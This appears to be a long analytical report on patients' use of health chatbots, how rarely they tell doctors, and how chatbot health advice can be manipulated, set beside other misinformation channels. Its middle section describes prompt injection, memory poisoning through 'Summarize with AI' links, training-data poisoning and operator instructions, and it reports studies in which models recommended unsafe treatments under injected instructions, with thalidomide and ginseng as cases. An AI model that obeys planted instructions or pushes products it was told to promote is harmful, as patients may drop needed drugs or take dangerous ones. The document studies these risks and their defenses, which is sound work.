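Doctors know that patients don't tell them about much of their chatbot use. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* reports that 29% of physicians said none of their patients had disclosed using a chatbot, while 30% believed that at least half of their patients used one. In Sermo's *Talking to patients about AI symptom checkers in healthcare*, a poll on an online network for physicians, 47% said patients rarely or never mentioned AI tools, and 28% said they discuss AI only if the patient brings it up. The second figure helps explain the first, since a patient who waits for such a doctor to ask won't mention it.

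Patients' fear that clinicians will react badly looks exaggerated. In the Zocdoc survey, 77% of providers felt positive about patients using AI for medical questions, and nearly four in five wanted to know about it. Foley and colleagues found that, in the studies that recorded a negative response, fewer than a fifth of patients who told a doctor about using complementary medicine received one.

Patients describe less positive reactions when they talk to clinicians about AI. In the Saudi survey, only about a third of respondents had told a clinician they used it. Of these, about half said the clinician made no comment, 28% said the clinician warned against AI, and 19% said the clinician was encouraging. Among the rare-disease respondents, 14 found their clinician supportive and nine found theirs skeptical.

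Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, got a more positive result, with 58% of 524 US adults describing their doctor's reaction as collaborative and 8% as dismissive or defensive. But everyone in the survey got this question, even if they had never discussed AI with a doctor, so some of the answers are probably guesses.

Discussing chatbot advice takes time, even for doctors who welcome the subject. In the Zocdoc survey, 83% of providers had corrected AI misinformation that a patient brought in, and 63% said that doing so took up more of the appointment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* quotes one exasperated response, "Then why are you here?", in its headline.

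How a doctor reacts could affect what the patient says next time. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) describes an earlier review by Lu and Schulz of patients who brought information from the internet. Doctors who approved of this worked through the information with the patient, while those who disliked it became defensive and discouraged searching. In four of the studies that Foley and colleagues reviewed, patients' reasons for not mentioning complementary medicine included a clinician's bad reaction in the past.

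### How often the check works

A doctor prevents harm from bad advice only if four things happen:

P(harm prevented) = P(visit before harm) × P(disclosure) × P(recognition) × P(change of course)

Each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened. Recognition means the doctor sees that the advice is bad, and a change of course means the patient then abandons it.

Researchers have measured disclosure much better than the other steps. HIT Consultant reports that 72% of providers in the Zocdoc survey claimed they could tell when a patient had used AI, but they would rarely find out about the patients they missed. Providers who notice AI use may also still miss bad advice. Almost any doctor would recognize the danger of replacing a statin with an unproven capsule, but the risks of an obscure herb are harder to recognize. Some doctors in the studies Foley and colleagues reviewed were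 reluctant to raise complementary medicine because they knew too little about it.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* found that patients trusted a chatbot less when its answers conflicted with their physicians' explanations. But one patient, Joe Riley, refused treatment for about a year against his oncologist's advice.

The table applies the formula to three hypothetical patients. The 50% disclosure rate for supplements lies between the US survey figures of 46% and 59%, and every other probability is an assumption.

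| Step | Replaces a statin with a capsule | Adds St John's wort to a drug it weakens | Rests at home with a brain hemorrhage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees a clinician before harm occurs | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Tells the clinician what matters | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Clinician recognizes the problem | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Patient changes course | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Harm prevented | 21% | 17% | 9% |

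The clinician's check fails for a different reason in each case. The hemorrhage patient only has to describe a sudden, severe headache, without mentioning the chatbot, but few such patients would reach a doctor in time. KFF found that 42% of users hadn't followed up with a provider, which is more worrying for a hemorrhage than for statins, where the patient may have years to mention the change.

The statin patient usually has time, so when her doctor fails to prevent the harm, it is mostly because she says nothing or refuses to change course. Her doctor would prevent the harm 6% of the time under pessimistic assumptions (80%, 33%, 70% and 30%) and 37% of the time under optimistic ones (95%, 59%, 95% and 70%).

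The formula also leaves out the possibility that a routine blood test shows her cholesterol has risen and prompts her doctor to ask whether she is taking her tablets. If such tests uncovered half of the cases that patients didn't mention, doctors would know about 75% of cases instead of 50%, and the share of harm prevented would rise from 21% to 32%. A patient taking St John's wort might have no such test, unless doctors already monitored blood levels of the drug it weakened.

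### Whether belief-matching advice keeps patients quiet

No study seems to have tested whether patients are less likely to tell a doctor about advice that agrees with their beliefs. Phreesia found that two in three patients who bring AI information to their doctor want to verify it. A patient who is already convinced has less reason to verify the advice, and if she expects her doctor to object, she has a reason to avoid the subject. An obstetrician-gynecologist on Sermo described patients who distrust doctors' first assessments and see a specialist "just to get the treatment AI gave them". Those patients speak up, but they want a prescription, and the statin patient doesn't need one for her capsule.

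If firm believers are less likely to tell their doctor and to change course, the averages in the table hide a large difference between them and open-minded patients. Suppose half of the patients who replace their statin are open-minded, with an 80% chance of telling the doctor and a 70% chance of then changing course. The other half are firm believers, with chances of 20% and 30%. The average for each step is still 50%. But with the same chances of a visit and of recognition, the doctor would prevent harm for 48% of the open-minded patients and only 5% of the believers.

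Chatbots can also prompt patients to raise a subject. Raynes and Maese report that 46% of recent users in the Gallup survey felt more confident talking with a provider or asking questions because of AI. Participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* usually described AI as a way to prepare for a consultation and understand it afterward, not as a substitute for a physician. Preparing this way may help patients raise embarrassing subjects. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of US adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Some of them may then tell a doctor, while others may feel they no longer need to.

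Whether a chatbot's agreement makes a patient more likely to tell her clinician probably depends on which belief it confirms. If it tells the statin patient that muscle pain is a known side effect, she may feel confident enough to complain to her doctor, who could then change the dose or the drug. If it tells her that the capsule works just as well, she has no question left for her doctor.

### Asking patients directly

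The best-supported way to raise disclosure is for clinicians to ask. Foley and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben-Arye and colleagues in which specific questions about dietary supplements more than doubled the disclosure rate. If routine questions raised the statin patient's chance of telling her doctor from 50% to 80%, the share of harm prevented would rise from 21% to 34%.

Some doctors already ask about AI too. In TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?*, Douglas Spotts, a family physician in Pennsylvania, says he asks patients what they have looked at online and what they have heard from influencers and AI. Nobody appears to have tested whether asking makes patients more likely to disclose chatbot use. It might work less well than asking about supplements if fear is the main reason patients don't disclose. Rodman tries to reduce that fear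 by telling patients that many doctors also use AI.

If the doctor asks about AI use, the statin patient could truthfully say that she had asked ChatGPT about cholesterol and leave out what the doctor most needs to know, that she had stopped her tablets. The doctor could find this out by asking whether she has stopped or changed any of her medicines, even if she never mentioned the chatbot. But full disclosure would prevent just 43% of the harm if only half of patients change course after hearing the doctor's objections.

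## How a chatbot's health recommendations can be manipulated

The maker of the statin patient's capsule would profit if chatbots recommended the capsule. To get those recommendations, it could hide instructions in web pages that a chatbot reads, publish articles for AI search tools to find, get false claims into the text that developers train models on, run its own chatbot, or pay another company to have its chatbot mention the capsule.

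### Hidden instructions

A chatbot that summarizes a web page reads all of its text, including text hidden from human visitors. If some of that text is a command, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* describes as input that the model interprets as instructions instead of data. Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment can try it, but it affects only people whose chatbot opens that page, and usually only for one conversation.

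The effect can last longer if the chatbot has a memory, a feature that saves facts about a user and applies them in later conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that exploited this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opened the visitor's own chatbot with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source from then on. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 such requests from 31 companies. All were legitimate businesses, and some were in health.

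Microsoft's findings are good evidence that ordinary companies will try to plant recommendations, but they don't show that any patient got bad advice. Microsoft counted attempts, not people who clicked or answers that changed. It also says that results varied between chatbots and over time, and that several behaviors people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. The one health request it published was meant to make a website a preferred source, not to promote a product. That may do little harm if the site is accurate, though Microsoft warns that a chatbot that trusts a site may also trust comments strangers leave there.

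### Articles written for AI search

The capsule's maker could also publish ordinary articles praising its product and wait for AI search tools to cite them. Marketers call this generative engine optimization. For years, a single article could reach everyone who asks a matching question. The article is public, but readers may not know who paid for it.

The best-known large attempt to manipulate chatbots is political. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published millions of articles that hardly anyone read. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Later that year, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a rate of 5%, and suggested that chatbots used such sites mainly when reliable ones had little on the question.

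If that explanation is right, supplement users are vulnerable to manipulation. Reputable pages contain little information about individual cholesterol supplements, so planted articles about the statin patient's capsule would have little competition.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker could instead plant false claims where developers collect training text. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training set with vaccine misinformation. Small models trained on it produced about 5% more harmful content, yet scored as well on standard medical tests as models trained on the original data.

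Poisoned training data could affect every user of a model until the developer replaced the model, and it would be the hardest kind of manipulation to spot. It would also be the least reliable kind for a seller, who couldn't know whether a developer would collect the planted text or whether later training would undo its effect.

Someone who controls a copy of a model can change it more directly. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* shows that malicious instructions and further training on poisoned responses can both alter models' medical answers. A company could do the same to a model that anyone can download, then offer it to patients as a health assistant.

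### Operators and sponsors

A chatbot's operator can manipulate its health recommendations without attacking the system, because the operator writes the standing instructions that the model follows in every conversation. In 2025, Modi and colleagues reported in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that they had used such instructions to make five models, all now old, give false health answers in a scientific tone. The models gave false answers to 88 of 100 questions. Four did so every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 40% of the time.

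Operators can also manipulate a chatbot's answers on a much larger scale. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including one about sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place, but they would have been much less likely to notice if the chatbot had recommended one brand of painkiller slightly too often.

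Payment can have the same effect as an instruction. The clearest example in healthcare involved software for doctors, not a chatbot. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, a maker of electronic health records, would pay $145 million to settle investigations. Among other things, the company had taken money from an opioid company to design alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe more opioids. The alerts ran from 2016 to 2019 and looked like neutral clinical guidance to the doctors who saw them. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that ads would not influence answers or appear near health topics. Users can't easily check whether an ad has influenced an answer, even though they can see whether one is there.

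| Route | Who could use it | Who would be affected | How long it would last | How visible it would be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions | Anyone who can publish or comment online | People whose chatbot opens the page or link | One conversation, or until the user clears the chatbot's memory | Hidden from readers, but detectable in the page or the memory |
| Articles for AI search | Anyone with a website | Everyone who asks a matching question | As long as AI tools cite the article | Public, though the sponsor may not be |
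| Poisoned training data | A skilled attacker who can predict what developers collect | Every user of the model | Until the developer replaces the model | Very low |
| Operator's instructions | The operator or an insider | The chatbot's users, from a handful to hundreds of millions | Until someone changes the instructions | Instructions are often private, but answers show a pattern |
| Paid recommendations | A sponsor and a willing operator | The chatbot's users | As long as the deal runs | Obvious if labeled, otherwise low |

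These entries are judgments rather than measurements. Articles written for AI search look like the capsule maker's most practical choice because they are cheap, can be legal and need nobody's cooperation. A large operator that took secret payments could do more damage, but would also have more to lose if anyone found out.

### The *JAMA Network Open* simulation

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens after an attacker has got hidden instructions into a conversation. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient describes a problem, asks for treatment and then asks whether the treatment is safe. When the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' software added a hidden instruction to the message. For the most dangerous treatments, it also added fabricated studies or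 guidelines.

The researchers ran each scenario three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small, cheap and now old models. That made 108 altered conversations, plus 108 unaltered ones for comparison. The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 94.4% of the altered conversations, compared with 3.7% of the unaltered ones. The GPT and Gemini models did so in every altered conversation. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36, and it refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

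The success rate was 100% in the moderate-harm scenarios. The paper reports 93.3% for high harm and 91.7% for extremely high harm, but it seems to have swapped these two figures. It lists four high-harm scenarios, which would make 36 conversations, and five extremely high-harm ones, which would make 45, yet it calculates the high-harm rate from 45 conversations and the extremely high-harm rate from 36. Either way, the models were hardly any more resistant when the advice was more dangerous.

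The models recommended red ginseng in all 45 conversations where the attack promoted it, including to patients who were having cancer treatment or had blood in their stool. The recommendation persisted in 41 of them (91%) when the patient asked for follow-up advice, compared with 69.4% across all scenarios. Lee and colleagues suggest that ginseng is easy to promote because it has some real but weak evidence behind it. Ginseng is also a more realistic danger than thalidomide because patients can buy it without a prescription.

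In October 2025, the researchers tried a refined version of the attack on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five attempts on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be about one in two even for the models where every attempt succeeded.

None of these percentages is the chance that a patient will get such an answer, because the simulation assumes that the attacker already has access to the conversation. The chance for a real patient is the product of two probabilities:

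P(manipulated answer) = P(attacker alters the conversation) × P(model complies once altered)

Lee and colleagues measured only how often the attack worked once a prompt had been manipulated. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a malicious browser extension altered the health questions of one chatbot user in 10,000. At the study's 94.4% success rate, slightly fewer than one user in 10,000 would get a manipulated answer. An attacker with that much control over the browser could also rewrite the answer on the screen, whether or not the model complied.

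The models may also be better at resisting attacks that arrive by other routes. In the simulation, the hidden instruction was part of the patient's own message, and developers train models to do what users ask. There is more reason for a model to ignore commands on a web page. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that only about 1% of attacks through web content succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser tool. That figure isn't directly comparable with Lee and colleagues' results, and both tests are more than a year old, but a model could plausibly resist attacks by one route much better than by another.

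### Whether altered advice would change people's choices

The closest test of health choices is a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 3,189 people in the UK, the US and India compared two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One worked better but had more side effects, or less certain ones. Participants said which they preferred, then either read slanted reviews or talked to a Gemini 3 Pro chatbot that was secretly promoting one of the two. Some chatbots had only this goal, while others were also told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

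| Result | Slanted reviews | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched preference, among those who leaned the other way | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Became much firmer, among those who already agreed or were neutral | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot that used manipulative tactics persuaded about 9 percentage points more people to switch than the reviews did. The chatbot that had only a hidden goal did no better than the reviews. Neither chatbot significantly changed how many people gave up money for a trial.

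The chatbots were compared with reviews that were also slanted and changed many people's preferences, so these results don't show that the chatbots had little effect. The results suggest that a seller who can already plant reviews would gain little persuasive power per person by using a chatbot. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and not very helpful, which the researchers think may be due to the model's safety training. The supplements were fictitious, so no participant had a long-held view of them, as a patient might of statins.

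Two other studies show how much a conversation can change people's views on politics, though neither tested health behavior. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analyzed 18,978 conversations in which AI or human persuaders tried to influence people in the UK. On policy questions, AI shifted opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

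AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the number of factual claims it made, whether or not they were accurate. When the researchers limited AI to writing at human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied (correlation 0.05). If the same is true of health, few patients would notice that a long, confident answer about a capsule was partly made up.

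AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by a follow-up five to ten months later. This decline would matter little to someone selling a capsule, who only has to convince a patient long enough to make a sale. A patient who stopped taking a statin could also stay off it out of habit after forgetting the argument.

Velez and colleagues tested persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. For eight weeks, 3,160 Americans used a chatbot built by the researchers. One version argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. On a yes-or-no measure of support, this moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero. Opinion moved by 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against the person's view throughout.

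Hidden persuasion had a smaller effect than the open conversation partly because 40% of people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the message about basic income. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. The chatbot usually mentioned basic income only briefly, in a conversation about something else. Patients would be more likely to encounter a hidden health message, because they raise the subject themselves. For example, a chatbot instructed to favor a capsule could wait until someone asked about cholesterol.

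A side experiment in the same study is a better model for the statin patient, because it combined a slanted chatbot with a conversation that was about the subject from the start. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced view and others a positive one. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open argument about basic income and 0.03 for eight weeks of hidden persuasion. However, attitudes to social media are very different from a decision to stop a prescribed drug.

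There is less evidence from real-world use than from experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. That is a fair challenge to the more alarming forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about health, because a modest rise in sales of one supplement could have many causes, whereas a political campaign's success would show up in votes or polls.

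### Whether a manipulator gains most by agreeing

A manipulator would presumably do best by telling people what they already believe. Patients appear somewhat more willing to accept advice that matches their beliefs, and they have less reason to check it with a doctor. Consistent with this, PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports that conservative-slanted AI summaries of historical events mainly influenced readers who were already conservative.

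A manipulator gains only from people who do something they would not otherwise have done, and many patients who already believe in the recommended treatment need no persuading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 firm believers in a capsule would replace their statin with it anyway, and that a chatbot's encouragement raises this to 85. Among 100 undecided patients, it raises the number from 10 to 25, and among 100 patients who trust their statin, from 1 to 3. The believers are the most likely to follow the advice, but the undecided patients account for 15 of the 22 additional people who switch.

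Most of the experimental evidence also counts against the inference. In the supplement study, the manipulative chatbot outperformed the reviews only among people who had leaned the other way. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that, among 1,968 people, conversations with AI reduced confidence in their political views for up to 21 days but didn't increase it, even when the AI tried to. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with relatively unfavorable starting views and 3.7 among those with relatively favorable ones. Some of these results may reflect the limits of the scale, since a person who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points.

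The inference is more plausible for brands. Someone who already wants a herbal capsule will buy one anyway, and a chatbot could steer her to a particular maker without changing any of her beliefs. The maker would gain a sale, but her health would suffer only if its capsule were worse than the one she would otherwise have bought, or if the advice also persuaded her to stop taking a prescribed statin.

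To settle the question, researchers would have to measure patients' beliefs about a treatment, then randomly assign them to a chatbot whose advice is slanted toward those beliefs, slanted against them, or neutral. They would need to record what patients did as well as what they thought, and whether they noticed the slant. The supplement study comes closest to this design, but its participants had only just formed their preferences and it had no neutral group. Velez and colleagues tested only arguments against people's views. A safe version of the experiment could use choices between harmless, equally effective products.

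### Defenses

No single defense prevents every kind of manipulation. Developers can separate a user's request from text that comes from a web page, filter out known attacks, and let users see and delete what a chatbot has stored. Microsoft says it does all three. Lee and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including checks on both inputs and answers, and want regulators to require tests against deliberate attacks.

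Simple instructions can also help. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a one-line warning sharply reduced how often chatbots elaborated on made-up medical terms. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that chatbots could either raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories. Telling the chatbots to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote them. However, an accuracy instruction offers little protection against a dishonest operator, who can leave it out.

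Outsiders can check for manipulation by regularly asking a chatbot the same health questions and looking for a sudden preference for one product. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where independent auditors could detect it. Users may also notice it. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people who used the persuasive version rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, which would give a commercial operator some reason to be careful.

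Such audits would miss manipulation that affects only one person's chatbot. If the statin patient had clicked a button that planted a recommendation in her chatbot's memory, an auditor using a fresh account would see nothing wrong. She could discover the planted recommendation by checking the saved memories or by asking a different chatbot the same question. But a second chatbot wouldn't help if both relied on the same planted article.

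## What harm existing channels of health misinformation do

If the capsule's maker got chatbots to recommend it, that would add to the false and misleading health claims people already get from social media, search results, the news and each other. The harm done by any of these channels depends on four quantities:

Harm = people reached × exposures per person × change in behavior per exposure × harm per changed decision

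Nobody seems to have measured all four for any channel. Researchers know most about social media, where platforms record what people see, and least about private conversations. Much of the evidence concerns COVID-19 vaccines, because in 2021 hundreds of millions of people had to decide whether to get one and governments counted the results.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the most complete estimate of harm from a single channel in *Science* in 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they reasoned that content changes behavior on a large scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it. They therefore measured persuasion and exposure separately and multiplied the two.

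VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one debunked claim lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly between people who were initially keen on the vaccine and those who were reluctant, so there was no sign that the claims worked best on people who already agreed with them.

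In the second experiment, 10,122 Americans went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared vaccine articles. Other people rated the headlines for how surprising, plausible and familiar they were, which political party they favored, and how strongly they suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Only the harm rating consistently predicted how much a headline lowered intentions to get vaccinated. Headlines from mainstream and low-quality sites did not differ significantly in their effect, and a headline's accuracy made no significant difference once the researchers had accounted for how harmful it made the vaccine seem.

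The researchers then used public ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. Facebook's data showed how many views each link had received, 2.7 billion in total. The researchers multiplied each link's predicted effect by its views to estimate its overall impact.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 8.7 million views among 233 million US users, or 0.037 views per user. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points, the flagged links would have lowered them by about 0.056 points per user, close to the 0.05 that CIDRAP reports from the paper. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times the effect of the flagged links.

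The unflagged stories did more harm than the flagged links because far more people saw them, even though each view did less harm. The most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* article headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", followed by a note that health officials were investigating. It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article contained no false statement for fact-checkers to flag, and it stated that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw it on Facebook probably read only the headline.

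Flagged links may have had so few views partly because Facebook deliberately showed them to fewer people. The 46-fold gap therefore doesn't mean that outright falsehoods would do little harm on a platform that didn't limit their reach.

Allen and colleagues estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have got vaccinated if Facebook users hadn't seen the skeptical content. A drop of 2.3 percentage points in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so the estimate implies that a little over half of them went unvaccinated as a result. That is close to the ratio Webb and Sheeran found between changes in intention and changes in behavior.

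The researchers randomly assigned the headlines, so participants' existing beliefs can't explain the 1.5-point drop. The multiplication is less reliable because it assumes the tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first, and because the experiments measured intentions immediately, before the effect could fade. On the other hand, the total leaves out videos, photos and text posts, since the Facebook data covered only links.

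Other experiments suggest that 1.5 points is toward the high end for a single post. *Fault Lines* (Council of Canadian Academies, 2023) cites an experiment in which five images containing vaccine misinformation lowered intentions by about 6%, or a little over 1% per image. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) found no significant change after a single exposure in three experiments. Accurate messages also have small effects. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions* (2022) pooled more than 800 experiments with public health advertisements on social media and found that they shifted opinions by about 1%, at a cost of $3.41 per person influenced.

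### Search results that favor the wrong answer

In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017), Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues tested whether biased search results change people's judgments about treatments. They asked 60 students whether each of ten treatments worked, including melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. They took the right answers from systematic reviews, according to which half of the treatments worked.

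Each student judged two of the treatments without search results. For each of the other eight, the student saw a page of ten results, eight of which favored the same answer. Students could say that the treatment helped, that it didn't help, or that the evidence was inconclusive. The researchers called a decision harmful if it was the opposite of the truth.

| Search results | First correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
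| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43% | 20% |
| Eight of ten wrong | Third | 23% | 41% |
| Eight of ten wrong | First | 23% | 35% |
| Eight of ten right | Third | 59% | 13% |
| Eight of ten right | First | 70% | 6% |

Students who saw mostly wrong results were less accurate than students who saw none, and less accurate than if they had picked one of the three answers at random. Half of those who judged cinnamon without results correctly said it didn't help diabetes, compared with none of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results. Among students who saw mostly wrong results, those who knew more about a treatment were right more often (34% compared with 20%), but they still did no better than students who saw no results.

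Pogacar and colleagues deliberately didn't ask students what they believed beforehand, because students who had stated a view might have been reluctant to abandon it. The answers given without search results show what the group would have decided anyway. On average, students made harmful decisions 20% of the time without search results and 38% of the time with mostly wrong results. So a little over half of the harmful decisions made with mostly wrong results would probably have happened anyway, and the search results added the other 18 percentage points.

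That is a large effect, but the students were only pretending to have a health question and couldn't run a second search. Real search pages could be similarly slanted at the time. Pogacar and colleagues cite a study in which about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results said the treatment helped. That average included treatments that do help, so it doesn't show how often a results page was mostly wrong, and search engines have changed since.

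The paper also describes Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with a rare cancer. His family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on an experimental treatment at a hospital he had found on the search engine Baidu, apparently through an advertisement. The treatment didn't help, and he died in 2016. Conventional treatment had already failed, so the advertisement may have cost the family money without shortening his life. China later required search engines to distinguish advertisements clearly from other results.

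### Broadcasters, public figures and friends

*Where people get their news influences their beliefs about vaccines* (2026) describes a 2025 Johns Hopkins survey of nearly 3,000 US adults. People who followed "new right" digital outlets were more than twice as likely to be vaccine-hesitant as people who never did. People who already distrusted vaccines may have chosen these outlets, so the difference doesn't establish the influence claimed in the article's title.

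Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues got closer to a causal estimate in a 2020 working paper. They compared two Fox News programs, one whose host warned about the coronavirus early and one whose host at first dismissed it. Counties where more people watched the dismissive program had more COVID-19 cases and deaths early in the pandemic. Viewers of the same network probably had similar beliefs to begin with, and the result held when the researchers used local sunset times to isolate differences in viewing unrelated to belief. They compared regular audiences, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a single broadcast.

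Public figures can also prompt people to try a treatment. *Event-Based Surveillance of Poisonings and Potentially Hazardous Exposures* recounts that President Trump called the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine a "game changer" at a press conference in March 2020. Reports followed of people taking it on their own, including some overdoses and deaths. Nobody counted how many of these people had heard the President, and some may have heard about the drug from scientists, who were also discussing it publicly.

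Personal networks are even harder to study, because friends tend to hold the same beliefs before they give each other advice. *Exposure and Reactions to Cancer Treatment Misinformation and Advice*, a US survey, found that about two in three adults were willing to intervene when they saw cancer treatment misinformation, but almost as many were willing to share it. Few could tell true claims from false ones. Family and friends may spread bad advice, but they may also correct it, as Joe Riley's son tried to do, and it is unclear which they do more.

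### Deaths attributed to COVID-19 misinformation

The Council of Canadian Academies, which assesses evidence for policymakers, convened a panel that simulated Canada's COVID-19 epidemic from March to November 2021. About 85% of the simulated people accepted vaccination, and the rest were split equally between reluctant and refusing. In a survey, 34% of reluctant people and 73% of refusers agreed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. The panel assumed that everyone who held this belief would otherwise have accepted the vaccine.

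With that change, 2.35 million more people got vaccinated in the simulation and 2,800 fewer died, a 35% reduction in deaths. Hospital costs fell by C$299 million. In a second version, the panel removed the belief that officials were covering up vaccine harms, and 2,900 fewer people died.

The model's weakest assumption is that these beliefs caused people to refuse. Someone who distrusts the government or fears needles may refuse first and agree afterward that the disease is exaggerated. The survey showed only that the beliefs and the refusals were correlated, so prior distrust could account for anything from a little to most of the 2,800 deaths. The results of the panel's sensitivity tests stayed within about 10% of the average, which is too narrow a range to include this uncertainty.

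The estimate is also hard to correct by scaling it down. When the panel assumed that everyone accepted the vaccine, nearly 2 million more people got vaccinated than in the first version, but this saved only about 200 more lives. Most of the benefit came from vaccinating older people before the autumn wave, so the number of deaths depends heavily on who refused and when.

*Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion from Hospitalizations* (Higgins, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulation to attribute 45,000 deaths and 66,000 hospitalizations in the United States in 2021 to misinformation. In an earlier conference abstract, *Cost of Vaccine Misinformation on the US Healthcare System*, the group says it based its estimates on how common misinformation and hesitancy were in each state and age group. Their range for deaths, 40,800 to 50,000, looks too narrow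 to reflect serious doubt about whether misinformation caused the hesitancy.

A much less precise Johns Hopkins estimate, as reported by the advocacy group Public Citizen, was that 2 million to 12 million US adults were unvaccinated because of misinformation in October 2021, causing $50 million to $300 million in harm a day. Both ends of these ranges work out to $25 per person per day, so the harm figures add no independent evidence about how many people misinformation had influenced.

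The Facebook study allows a rough check on these totals. In the Canadian simulation, vaccinating 1,000 more people prevented about 1.2 deaths. At that rate, 3 million more vaccinated Americans would have meant about 3,600 fewer deaths. The US death rate from COVID-19 in 2021 was between three and four times Canada's, which would raise the estimate to perhaps 13,000. Facebook links were only one source of misinformation, so 45,000 deaths from all sources is possible, but the other sources would have had to cause most of them.

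### The methanol poisonings in Iran

In early 2020, Iran had the largest methanol poisoning outbreak on record. Methanol is an industrial alcohol that can cause blindness and death. In *Double trouble*, Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues (2020) counted 5,876 hospitalizations and 800 deaths between late February and early May. They wrote that false claims about alcohol preventing or curing COVID-19 had "seemingly triggered" the outbreak, but that they didn't know how many people drank for that reason.

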